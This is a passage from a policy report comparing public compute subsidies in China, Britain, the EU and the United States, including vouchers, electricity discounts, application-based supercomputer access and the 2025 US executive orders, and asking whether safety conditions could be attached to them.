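Many other cities and provinces have issued model vouchers since 2024, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Jiangsu province launched token, data and model vouchers in October 2026 (许, 2026, *三张补贴券为AI研发“精准加油”*). *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) lists token vouchers in Yangzhou and in a district of Wuhan, each with a budget of 10 million yuan a year.

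Compute vouchers help whoever is training a model, including newcomers, while model vouchers bring customers to developers that already have a good model. When chips are sold out, model vouchers also move chips from research to serving those customers. This could slow capability work for a while, although the extra income helps pay for more chips later.

The amounts are still small. At a 65% subsidy, E-Town's whole programme of 100 million yuan would support 154 million yuan of model use. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has annual recurring revenue of 1.7 billion yuan from its model platform alone, according to a broker's report by 章 (2026). The purchases E-Town could support are worth about 9% of that.

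### Half-price electricity for domestic chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had cut the electricity bills of some of China's largest data centres by up to half. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper that relayed the report, said the discounts were offered in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia and benefited companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that the discounts go to centres that use domestic rather than foreign chips.

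These provinces have plenty of energy, and the state already wanted data centres there. Since 2022 a national project has encouraged companies to build them in the west, near large wind and solar farms (Ye, 2025, *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*).

In September 2025 the central government banned certain Nvidia chips. Companies that switched to Huawei and Cambricon chips found that these used more electricity, and several complained to regulators. Provinces then offered discounted electricity and cash to compete for large data centres.

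Epoch AI estimates that electricity makes up about 7% of the cost of computing in a typical American data centre, so half-price power would lower that cost by about 3.5%, or about eight cents an hour on an H100 that rents for $2.35. A Chinese chip that needs more power for the same work has a larger electricity bill, so the discount saves more. The table compares the cost of a fixed amount of computing on both kinds of chip, with Nvidia chips at full-price power set to 100 and all costs other than electricity assumed equal.

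| Electricity a domestic chip uses for the same work | Cost at full-price power | Cost at half-price power |
|---|---|---|
| As much as an Nvidia chip | 100 | 96.5 |
| One and a half times as much | 103.5 | 98.3 |
| Twice as much | 107 | 100 |
| Three times as much | 114 | 103.5 |

If a domestic chip uses twice as much electricity as a foreign one, the discount exactly offsets the extra electricity cost. If it uses more than twice as much, it still costs more to run.

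Prices in Shantou, a port city in Guangdong, also suggest a small effect. With a local voucher, a company can rent server space for under 520 yuan per kilowatt a month, including electricity, according to 汕头发布 (2026). An H100 with its share of the server draws about 1.3 kilowatts, so its space and electricity cost about 14 cents an hour. The voucher is worth 13 yuan a day per rack, so without it the cost would be 24 cents at most. Halving the full 24 cents, which includes building rent as well as electricity, would save 12 cents, or 5% of a $2.35 hourly rent for the GPU.

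In the 2023 model with β = 0.5, a 3.5% cut in the price of compute raises a developer's performance by about 1.8%. The developer's chance of beating an equal rival rises from 50% to 50.4%, so the discount alone barely changes the race.

But cheaper electricity is worth far more to large companies than a voucher, because their electricity bills are so large. At American prices, a 100 MW site spends about $59 million a year on power, and halving that bill would save 20 times the most that Shenzhen gives any one voucher holder. A government would therefore have more leverage over its largest developers through electricity discounts than through vouchers.

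### How companies met the condition

A 3.5% saving is unlikely to persuade a company to give up better chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their notes on Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that Chinese engineers described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones.

The government had already banned some Nvidia chips, and by November 2025 it had also banned foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive any state money. The discount then lowered the cost of a switch to domestic chips that companies partly had to make anyway. This evidence doesn't show how many would have switched for cheap power alone.

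Inspectors can easily check a chip's origin by looking at it and at the purchase records. But the condition applies to a data centre, and a company can use more than one. It can fill one in Gansu with Huawei chips, collect the discount there and train its best model elsewhere. Graylin and colleagues report that the most advanced Chinese models still rely largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which developers access through partners abroad. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has allegedly used such chips in Southeast Asia.

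Compute reserved for safety work raises the same substitution problem. A safety rule for one subsidised site would also be weak, because a company could train its riskiest model at another site. The rule would have to cover every model the company builds, at any site.

Companies have nevertheless moved some work to domestic chips. Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move less demanding work first, such as fine-tuning and answering users' queries, and to shift their main training runs only once Huawei's newest system proves reliable or Nvidia chips become too hard to get.

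Graylin and colleagues write that China's central and local governments both want shares in startups, as the Indian government does with Sarvam AI, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

### Registration instead of safety

Shenzhen's vouchers carry no condition on the chips' origin. The city's official checklist for 2026, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, has seven points, including a valid contract, a clean record with public money and no double funding beyond 50% of the contract. None of them concerns a model's behaviour. Applicants whose work raises questions of research ethics or safety must obey the law and attach any approvals it requires, and the 2026 payment rules list AI among the fields that raise such questions. These legal duties apply whether or not a company seeks a voucher.

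Shanghai's compute vouchers don't exclude foreign chips either. The sample entry in the city's form is an A800, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The city favours domestic chips in other ways. It pays up to 10% of the cost of building domestically controlled computing facilities, and it wants such compute to exceed 70% of its total by 2027, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025).

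Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, generally pays up to 30% of the rent for compute on domestic chips and 10% for other compute, with a limit of 500,000 yuan a year for each user, according to 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). At those rates, a user pays 70% of the price of domestic compute and 90% of the price of other compute, so domestic compute could be priced about 29% higher for the same work and the user would still pay the same. This favors domestic chips much more strongly than half-price electricity does, but only for small users, because a company reaches the limit once it spends about 1.7 million yuan a year on domestic compute.

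A few places reward developers for registering generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. Chen reports that Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 50% of the cost of training or running models, but only to companies that have registered a model or an algorithm. In March 2025 Zhuhai proposed a higher subsidy rate for registered services in a draft for public comment (珠海市, 2025). Model vouchers generally give sellers a reason to register instead, because holders can spend them only on registered models, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

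| Programme | What earns the better terms | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Power discounts in western provinces | Domestic chips | Up to half the electricity bill |
| Wenzhou compute voucher | Domestic chips | 30% of rent instead of 10% |
| Shantou compute voucher | At least 80% renewable power and an efficient building | 13 yuan a day per rack |
| Zhuhai's draft compute voucher | A registered AI service | 60% of the bill instead of 50% |
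| Haizhu subsidy | A registered model or algorithm | Up to 50% of the bill instead of nothing |

Zhuhai's draft shows how a cap on subsidies can weaken the incentive to meet a condition. A company could receive at most 10 million yuan a year. At the 50% rate, it would reach that cap by spending 20 million, so a company that spent more would gain nothing from registering. The registration bonus would be largest for a company that spent 16.7 million yuan, at about 1.7 million. A safety bonus with the same cap would matter least to the largest developers, which can build the most dangerous models.

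Registration is the closest thing to a safety condition in these programmes, but it mostly concerns the content a model produces. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese regulators focus on information security and on keeping AI content within state rules, and much less on catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Developers told the researchers that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. A voucher that requires registration therefore gives a company another reason to do what regulators expect, but no reason to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

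City officials also have little reason to ask for more. Their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. A mayor who required safety tests could lose companies to another city, just as competition can lead two rival states to both subsidise. Only a national rule would remove this pressure. 华龙网's *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业* (2026) reports that Chongqing joined the competition between cities in November 2026, with compute subsidies of up to 10 million yuan.

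A voucher would also be too small to give the government much leverage over a leading developer. Shenzhen's maximum of 10 million yuan is about 0.6% of Zhipu's platform revenue, so Zhipu would be better off declining the voucher if the attached safety rule cost more than that. But a new company that gets its first year of compute free from Shanghai would probably accept almost any test.

China has people who could run such tests. Triolo describes the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory as perhaps the country's most capable institution for evaluating advanced models, and its OpenCompass system covers hundreds of tests. But there is little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, and competitors might object to it as a judge because it builds its own models. Shanghai already offers up to 20 million yuan for platforms in areas such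 as security governance and testing. The city could make its compute vouchers depend on a test from one of these platforms, but its measures don't.

### Vouchers in a shortage

One objection to vouchers is that they add no chips to a sold-out market. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers access to advanced chips the biggest technical limit on Chinese AI and argues that the vouchers are too small to pay for training large general models. Shenzhen's maximum voucher, for example, supports a contract of 20 million yuan, which would rent only about 144 H100s for a year at the March 2026 price.

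China's models processed 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026, according to Chen. In the first quarter of 2026, Zhipu raised the price of access to its models by 83%, and use still grew by 400%. Better models probably explain much of that growth, but customers who keep buying at such prices do not need a 30% discount to persuade them to buy. If every renter in a sold-out market had a 30% voucher, rents could rise by up to 43%, enough to cancel the discount.

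Most renters do not have a voucher. Shanghai had more than 120,000 petaflops of AI compute in early 2026, according to 乔 and 黄 (2026), in *上海智算产业向高质量要生产力*. At the usual rate of about one petaflop per H100, that equals about 120,000 H100s, so the 18,700 that the city's vouchers could support for a year are about 16% of the total. The vouchers would therefore mainly move chips towards the holders, often small companies that train specialised models. The objection that this adds no compute is correct, but a city that wants more AI startups may be satisfied with the reallocation.

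The electricity discount and Wenzhou's two rates do more to address the shortage itself because they encourage buyers to choose chips that China can make. The United States can block sales of Nvidia chips, but it has much less control over how many chips Huawei sells. Steady demand for domestic chips gives their makers a reason to expand, but this takes years, and in the meantime users have to work with slower chips and do extra engineering.

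Graylin describes the shortage in 2026 as a managed condition rather than a crisis. Developers still want more of the best chips, but they have found several ways to cope:

- They rent Nvidia chips abroad for their most demanding training runs.
- They adapt their models to domestic chips, which costs engineers' time.
- They improve their algorithms, so that each model needs less compute.

Chipmakers are adapting too. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips to work almost like one large computer. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models, but much less useful for lowering the cost of answering users.

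The 2023 model treats a developer's productivity *B* as fixed, so a higher price can only reduce how much compute a developer buys and how well its models perform. Chinese developers seem to have raised *B* as well. They would keep the methods they used to do so if chips became plentiful again, so a period of expensive compute may slow a race less than the model predicts, and cheap compute afterwards may speed it up more. Graylin similarly concludes that American export controls hurt Chinese developers, but that tightening them further would achieve less now that adaptation has become routine.

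Several people told Graylin that the shortage makes AI less safe, because a company without enough chips will cut back on testing. They argued that if the United States cared about safety, it would let China have more compute. People who want American chips have an interest in saying so. Their account also fits poorly with Graylin's finding that most leading Chinese developers treat safety as a compliance matter. A company with that attitude would probably use most of any extra chips to build better models.

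The argument could still be partly true. In the 2026 model, extra resources make a race between two firms safer, and in the 2023 model, cheaper compute helps when θ is low. Shanghai could find out with its existing tools by offering free compute only for safety tests and checking the logs. The shortage was part of the problem if developers then ran many more tests, but not if they left the offer unused.

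## Britain and the European Union: public supercomputers shared out by application

Britain and the European Union buy supercomputers and give away time on them, whereas Chinese cities mostly pay part of a company's rent for chips. Reviewers or officials choose among applicants, so this is rationing rather than a price cut. Governments can also attach conditions more easily this way, because public bodies decide who uses the machines and can remove users.

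### Britain's machines

Britain's programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, which are comparable to H100s (OECD, *AI Research Resource (AIRR)*, 2026). It cost £225 million, or about $300 million (Olson, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, 2026). A second machine, Dawn, opened at Cambridge with 1,024 Intel chips, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a machine called Zenith there.

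The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". One exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published by DSIT, the science department at the time, puts the cost at over £1 billion, with annual spending set to pass £300 million in 2029.

Twenty supercomputers the size of Isambard would hold about 109,000 chips. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 140 MW. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site was already seven times that size in November 2026. DSIT forecasts that Britain will need at least 6,000 MW of data centres suited to AI by 2030 and expects private companies to build nearly all of it.

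### Who may apply

The AIRR is open to universities, companies, charities and public bodies through several routes. The limits in the table come from the OECD, the *AI open access call* (2026) from the research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), and Government Technology's *First companies to receive support from Sovereign AI*. The last column converts the largest grant into the number of chips it could keep running continuously.

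| Route | Main users | Most GPU hours per project | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users | 10,000 over 3 months | 5 chips |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 over 3 months | 9 chips |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Research teams and partnerships | 150,000 over 6 months | 34 chips |
| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Larger projects in priority fields | 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | 320 or 160 chips |
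| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that officials judge strategically important | 1 million | 114 chips for a year |

The open access call offered 8 million hours in all, about 17% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Six projects of the largest size would have needed more than those 8 million hours.

Academics pay nothing, but a business has to contribute its own money because British subsidy law limits the public share of a project's cost. For industrial research, free compute can cover at most 70% of the cost for a small company and 60% for a medium-sized one. A small company that receives compute worth £70,000 must spend at least £30,000 itself, for instance on software or staff.

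### How reviewers rank the applications

For the 2026 call, UKRI set out this procedure:

1. Staff check that the applicant is eligible and that the project fits one of the priority fields.
2. Each applicant scores up to five other applications. Anyone who misses the deadline for reviews is out of the competition. Applicants never score proposals that compete with their own for the same ranking.
3. The scores place each application in one of three tiers. The top tier has first call on the hours, and a partial lottery decides close cases.
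4. Applications in the middle tier may also enter a partial lottery, until the hours run out.
5. UKRI and the department make the final decision.

Using applicants as reviewers eases a shortage of reviewers. For *FAIR-Compute*, a study of how time on British research computers is allocated, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations that run or fund them. They concluded that human review, rather than hardware, limits how fast these systems can grow. Operators estimated that a review takes 60 to 100 person-hours, and some users wait months for an answer.

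Reviewers score each project on its fit with the priority fields, its ambition, its need for more compute, and "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations", including how the applicant will manage them. The last criterion is the closest the call comes to a safety condition. Applicants meet it with a written answer, which other applicants judge, and no criterion requires a safety test of the finished model. UKRI (2025) asked much the same question in an earlier round, in which two outside reviewers assessed each application.

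### Reserved time for safety research

DSIT guaranteed a share of the AIRR's time to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. This is the only AIRR time reserved for AI safety research. The institute decides how to use its share. The plan doesn't specify how many hours it will get.

Safety is not among the open competition's 2026 priorities, which are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025) also left safety out of its four priority areas, although UKRI's earlier invitation to test the machines, *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*, had listed it as an example of suitable basic research. A university team that studies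 deception in language models can still apply, but it has to present its work as something on the list, such as new algorithms for scientific discovery.

Giving supercomputer time to the AI Security Institute avoids the problem of substitution between public and private compute, because the institute has no competing product to which it could move chips. But the institute tests other people's systems and does not try to build AGI, so it isn't the safety-first public developer in the 2026 model, and private firms have no reason to slow down because of it.

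### The route for start-ups

Start-ups apply for public compute through Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund with £500 million. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund judges applicants on their importance to British capability, their growth plans, the quality of their research and whether they need a lot of compute. Its focus areas include next-generation models, health, systems with both civilian and military uses, and "trust & assurance", which could cover some safety work.

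Six companies received supercomputer time in April 2026. One of them, Cosine, a London start-up that builds coding models, got 500,000 GPU hours, and the fund secured an option to join its next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). The technology news site DIGIT reports that the state has a right of first refusal on future investment in several of the six.

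At the March 2026 rent for an H100, Cosine's GPU hours were worth about $1.2 million, enough for the fund to ask for a modest safety rule in return. But the fund's published terms are due diligence and compliance with the law, including copyright law. Like India and South Korea, Britain has used its bargaining power mainly to get stakes in the companies it supports.

The fund could probably ask for more. In its first three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 1.4 times what all of Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The government responded in June by doubling the start-ups' share.

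### What the first evaluation found

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation of the AIRR's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. The consultants called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" by the standards of public infrastructure. About two in five users said that access had led to a new innovation, product or service, though these are self-reports from people who had just received free compute. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs that it was starting to run short as the start-ups arrived.

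A second consultancy, Technopolis, estimates that Britain now needs 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and that national facilities meet about 15% of current demand for advanced compute. The two estimates can't be measuring the same demand, because 15% of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, a hundred times the most that Isambard-AI could supply.

 

Technopolis warns that its survey drew mostly on people who already use national facilities, which may explain the 15%. Isambard-AI covers little more than 0.1% of the 33 billion hours. The AIRR is very important to universities but has little effect on the total amount of AI work in Britain.

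### The European Union's machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, 32 European countries and three private members, provides the EU's public supercomputers. The EU budget and the participating states split the cost equally, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). EuroHPC reserves half of the computing time for researchers based in the EU, and member states control the rest. Research projects pay nothing, and start-ups and smaller companies get special terms.

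AI Factories are centres built around these supercomputers, with AI chips, data and expert help for start-ups. EuroHPC had chosen 19 of them by October 2025.

In October 2024, before the first AI Factories, the Ada Lovelace Institute recorded that users of the EU's public supercomputers had to be based in a participating country and that researchers also had to publish. Neither condition makes a model safer. The EU's main safety duties are in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they use a public machine. A developer could avoid a condition on public compute by renting chips elsewhere, but it can't avoid the Act that way if it wants to sell in Europe.

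Gigafactories are a much larger project. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, as many as Solstice in the United States. Private investors would pay most of the cost. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest. In January 2026 EU governments changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could take part, which gave the project a legal basis, but no sites had been chosen by then.

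Private money would probably weaken any condition the state sets on using the machines. If the state pays for a third of a site and controls a third of its time, a safety rule covers only that third, and a developer that dislikes the rule can buy time from the private owners at the same site. DSIT wants private partners to help build and perhaps run new AIRR machines too, and plans to rent some of the capacity from cloud companies.

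### What the records show

A government that attaches a condition to compute has to find out whether users meet it. Zachariadis and colleagues found that British research computers record what a user reserved, but not how much useful work the chips did.

If a user reserves 100 chips for ten hours but the program keeps only 40 of them busy, the system records 1,000 chip-hours, although the chips worked for only 400. Most systems also charge for the reservation, so users have little reason to ask for less. They often request more time than they need because the system stops any job that overruns.

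Measuring more accurately how busy the chips are would still not show whether the work was worth doing. In one of the study's simulations, 500 jobs each had a deadline and a scientific value. A schedule made with full knowledge of every job finished all 500 on time and kept the machine 61% busy. Ordinary scheduling rules kept it about 82% busy but finished only about 340 jobs on time and lost around a third of the value. The values were invented for the test, so the size of the loss means little, but the simulation illustrates how a busier machine can deliver less scientific value.

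Reservation records alone could not show that a company had met a safety condition. If a start-up received 500,000 hours and promised to spend 100,000 of them on safety tests, the records could confirm that it booked 100,000 hours under a project called "safety tests". They would not show whether half of the chips had stood idle, or whether the company had used them to train its next product.

Zachariadis and colleagues propose a common standard for recording what each job requested and what it consumed, and then checks that compare the two. Users who keep requesting too much would lose some priority but could appeal. DiRAC, a computing service for physicists, already reviews small projects that use less than 50% of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80%. The study's first estimate is that the standard and the checks would cost about £230,000, a thousandth of the price of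 Isambard-AI.

These checks would expose the idle chips but not the disguised training run, because they measure quantities and not what a program does. To detect the training run, inspectors would need to see users' code and results, as under the AI Futures Project's proposal. Even the basic logs could be hard to get. Zachariadis and colleagues asked British operators for anonymised job records, but none could release them on workable terms before the project ended because of privacy, paperwork and staff time, so the team had to use American data. A government that wants to check whether users meet a condition should therefore make them agree to share their logs before they get any computing time.

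Some of the study's evidence is thin. Its survey had ten respondents, all of whom run, fund or support the machines, and each simulated result comes from a single run of data. The gap between reserved and useful time is better supported than the other findings because operators with different interests described the same gap.

Pausing access gives a public operator a strong means of enforcement. UKRI and the department reserve the right to pause any user's access to make room for urgent national work. They could write a similar clause for users who break a safety promise. The pause would take effect at once, whereas a city that has already paid out a voucher has to try to recover the money.

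### The case for conditions

In *Computing Commons*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) draw on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts to argue that access to public compute should come with conditions. Taxpayers pay for it, they argue, so the public should benefit, and without conditions a few private companies may keep most of the gains. They suggest that users should publish their findings and share the models they train, but could still sell products based on them. Governments could also require responsible development and safety testing, with advice from regulators and standards bodies.

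Officials in most of the countries studied were already considering conditions of some kind. Open publication and particular licences were the most common, and few governments asked for shares or a cut of the profits. Britain's options on start-ups depart from that pattern.

Publication can conflict with safety. If a company must share a model that could help someone design a weapon, anyone who downloads it can strip out its safeguards. Publication could also speed up a race, because the leading developers would learn from the subsidised ones without having to publish anything themselves. A government that wants both publication and safety would have to run the safety test first and release the model only if it passes.

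Davies and Vipra also warn that public compute can end up subsidising the companies that already dominate the market. Some of their interviewees described schemes in which the state needlessly helps pay for deals between large domestic companies that train models and large foreign chip suppliers. Buying hardware only for AI makes this worse, because the state then has few sellers to choose from and little bargaining power.

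The AIRR's rules deal with only part of this problem. Its free computing time goes mainly to universities and smaller companies. The 2026 call lists subsidy rates only for small and medium-sized businesses, although the 2025 round also let large ones claim up to half of a project's cost. But the money for the machines still goes to established suppliers such as Nvidia.

Davies and Vipra recommend independent bodies, protected from lobbying, to allocate compute, with some capacity set aside for testing hardware from smaller firms. They add that public compute can't break up a concentrated market by itself, so competition authorities would also have to act, for example by requiring fair access to CUDA, the software that Nvidia's chips depend on.

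### Whether conditions drive users away

One objection is that a company will rent chips from a cloud provider instead if the burden of a condition outweighs the value of the free compute. Davies and Vipra partly agree, cautioning that overly strict requirements could deter valuable research.

India's programme supports the objection, because chips there stood idle even without a safety rule. If inconveniences such as seven-day leases can put people off, a demanding audit certainly could. British applicants also have another public option, as DSIT points out, because they can apply for time on EuroHPC's machines and in its AI Factories.

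The effect of attaching conditions to the use of public supercomputers depends on who uses them. In the Technopolis survey, industry relied heavily on commercial cloud services, while national facilities supplied just under a third of the compute that academics used. Universities would find a condition harder to avoid than companies would, but few universities are competing to build the most capable models.

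Start-ups fall in between, and for now they are queuing for computing time. If a safety rule drove away half of the applicants to Sovereign AI, and the rest wanted as much as the average applicant, they would still request over 33 million hours, about 70% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. Britain could therefore fill the share it sets aside for start-ups with companies that had agreed to safety tests. The companies that left would be those that could afford to rent chips at the market price, and their models may well be the ones that most need testing.

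## The United States: research compute and federal sites with conditions

The United States also allocates research compute by application, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The programme is far too small to matter to frontier developers. Federal land for very large data centres could have mattered to them, and in January 2025 the government offered it to companies that accepted security rules and agreed to let officials evaluate their models. A new president withdrew those terms six months later.

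### A national resource for researchers

In 2020 Congress asked for a plan to give researchers outside the richest companies and universities enough compute and data to work on AI. The NAIRR Task Force, twelve experts from universities, government and private organisations, published the plan as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The task force requested $2.6 billion over six years, including $2.25 billion for computers, data and software, to be spent in three rounds of $750 million so that the equipment stayed up to date. By Epoch AI's estimate, the whole budget would run a one-gigawatt data centre for less than four months.

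The main users would be researchers and students at American universities, non-profits and federal agencies, along with small companies that hold federal research awards. Larger companies could use a limited amount of compute for work in the public interest. An independent organisation would run the system under a committee of federal agencies. The task force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters.

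Congress had still not authorised the full National AI Research Resource in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, has instead run a pilot since January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). Federal agencies lend time on their supercomputers, and companies donate cloud credits. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves 2025) estimates that the pilot's computing power amounts to about 5,000 H100s, slightly less than Britain's Isambard-AI.

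Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. If they had all used the pilot's chips at once, each would have had five or six. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes projects such as a model that identifies crop pests and software that plans radiotherapy for cervical cancer, neither of which competes with a frontier developer.

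In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will run the NAIRR's website, coordinate the organisations that supply compute, train users and move the useful parts of the pilot into a permanent system. The award lasts up to five years and can't pay for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Over the full five years it provides about $7 million a year, compared with the $55–65 million a year the task force had budgeted for this work alone.

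### More compute, more review

While the task force was still working, Heim and Anderljung (2022), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, suggested a way to attach safety conditions to public compute. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, they argued that projects receiving more compute should face more review.

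For a small request, the researchers would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct. Staff would then make spot checks to see whether they were using the compute as they had said. For the largest requests, Heim and Anderljung suggested several further duties:

- The developers would follow the risk management framework that NIST, the federal standards agency, was then writing.
- They would go through a longer review and agree policies on publishing and using the model.
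- Outside auditors or "red teams", who attack a system to find its flaws, would look for risks. The developers could also let a few dozen researchers use the model early and pay them for any flaws they found.
- A very capable model might be available only through an online interface with monitoring and filters, not as a download.

Compute is a rough measure of danger, but Heim and Anderljung thought it better than the alternatives. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more good or harm. There is no agreed measure of training data quality, and a project's stated purpose is a poor guide, since someone could use a drug-discovery tool to design toxic substances. Heim and Anderljung still wanted stricter rules in fields such as health care, and lower thresholds in fields such as protein folding, where leading models need little compute.

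They proposed setting the thresholds as a fraction of the compute used in a leading model's final training run. For the pilot, almost any such threshold would be too high to catch much. All the pilot's chips together would need about ten months at top speed to complete one leading training run, and a team using 50 of the chips for a month would complete only 0.1% of one. Very few projects would therefore need extra review, so it would add little work, but it would miss a small model built for a dangerous purpose unless officials also considered each project's subject.

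The task force did adopt a higher bar for larger requests, but to ration compute. Under its plan, staff would approve requests worth about $1,000 within two weeks, and expert panels would review large ones every quarter. Applicants for large amounts would describe their work, its funding and the compute they needed. The panels would not give big models extra scrutiny for possible danger.

The task force dealt with harm separately, recommending yearly training for every user and an ethics board to help write criteria for judging proposals on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It wanted the operator to "consider" the NIST framework in its policies, whereas Heim and Anderljung wanted the largest projects to follow it. NSF's description of the new centre's tasks doesn't include a review of risks, but the centre is still working out how the permanent system will operate and could add one.

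### What the January 2025 order required

President Joe Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order covered "frontier AI data centers", meaning sites that could be used to develop a model about as good as the best of its time.

1. The Defense and Energy Departments would each try to find at least three suitable sites on their land by the end of February 2025.
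2. They would open a competition by the end of March. Applicants would describe the AI training they planned for the site and their security measures.
3. The departments would announce any winners by 30 June.
4. The winners would lease the land, with targets of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

A company had to pay all the costs, including market rent for the land. It would gain time, because agencies had to give these sites priority for permits and help them get grid connections. In return, the departments had to include certain terms in the leases, as far as the law allowed and where they judged that the terms served national security or the public interest. Four of these terms concerned security and the models themselves.

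- **Security.** The company had to follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered buildings, equipment, data and model weights (a trained model's parameters) at the site or in work done there. The Commerce Department would choose the standards through NIST and its AI Safety Institute, after consulting defence, energy and intelligence officials.
- **Evaluation.** The owner or operator had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations. It applied to models that anyone developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. The evaluations would assess national-security risks and "other significant risks".
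- **Investors.** The company had to report who financed the site and the models there, and limit the involvement of anyone whom the departments considered a security risk.
- **Government use.** The company had to join regular assessments of what its models meant for national security. It also had to offer the government access to them for such work on terms no worse than market rates.

The evaluation term was mild. It set no standard for models to meet and no deadline for finishing the tests, and it gave the institute no power to delay a release. A company could have cooperated fully and still released a model that did badly. The term also applied only at the site, so a developer could have kept its riskiest model on machines elsewhere. Chinese companies can avoid the condition on cheap electricity in the same way.

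A mild condition, such as helping the institute with its tests, is easier for developers to accept. By Epoch AI's figures, a finished one-gigawatt site that stood idle for a month waiting for a grid connection would cost its owner about $650 million, excluding power. Avoiding that delay would be worth far more than the cost of helping with the tests. The energy terms would probably have put off more developers. By the time a site opened, its owner needed enough new clean power, deliverable to the site, to match its use hour by hour. Companies also had to plan to offer spare compute to start-ups and to buy some American-made chips or help to qualify them.

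Biden's order justified the security and evaluation terms as part of keeping the country's lead in AI. It said that building AI at home would stop adversaries from using powerful systems against the United States, and that the laboratories therefore needed better protection. It also said that national security required more work to "evaluate and manage risks related to the powerful capabilities" of future models. The clean-power term was meant to stop data centres from raising emissions or taking clean electricity from other users. Companies had to pay their own costs so that household bills would not rise.

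### What the July 2025 order kept and dropped

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order kept the offer of federal land and the aim of faster permits but dropped every condition on AI models.

| Subject | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Open competition for leases | Sites for developers after talks with industry, and competitive leases on military land |
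| Permits | Priority for data centres on federal sites | Faster reviews for large projects on any land |
| Public money | Companies pay all costs, though agencies look into loans | Loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Security of model weights | Federal standards | No term |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No term |
| Investors | Reporting, with limits on some investors | No term |
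| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power term |
| Start-ups | Plan to offer spare compute | No term |

Some general security language remains. Leases on military land are subject to "security and force protection considerations", and financial support must be consistent with national security. Neither provision gives officials a right to evaluate a model.

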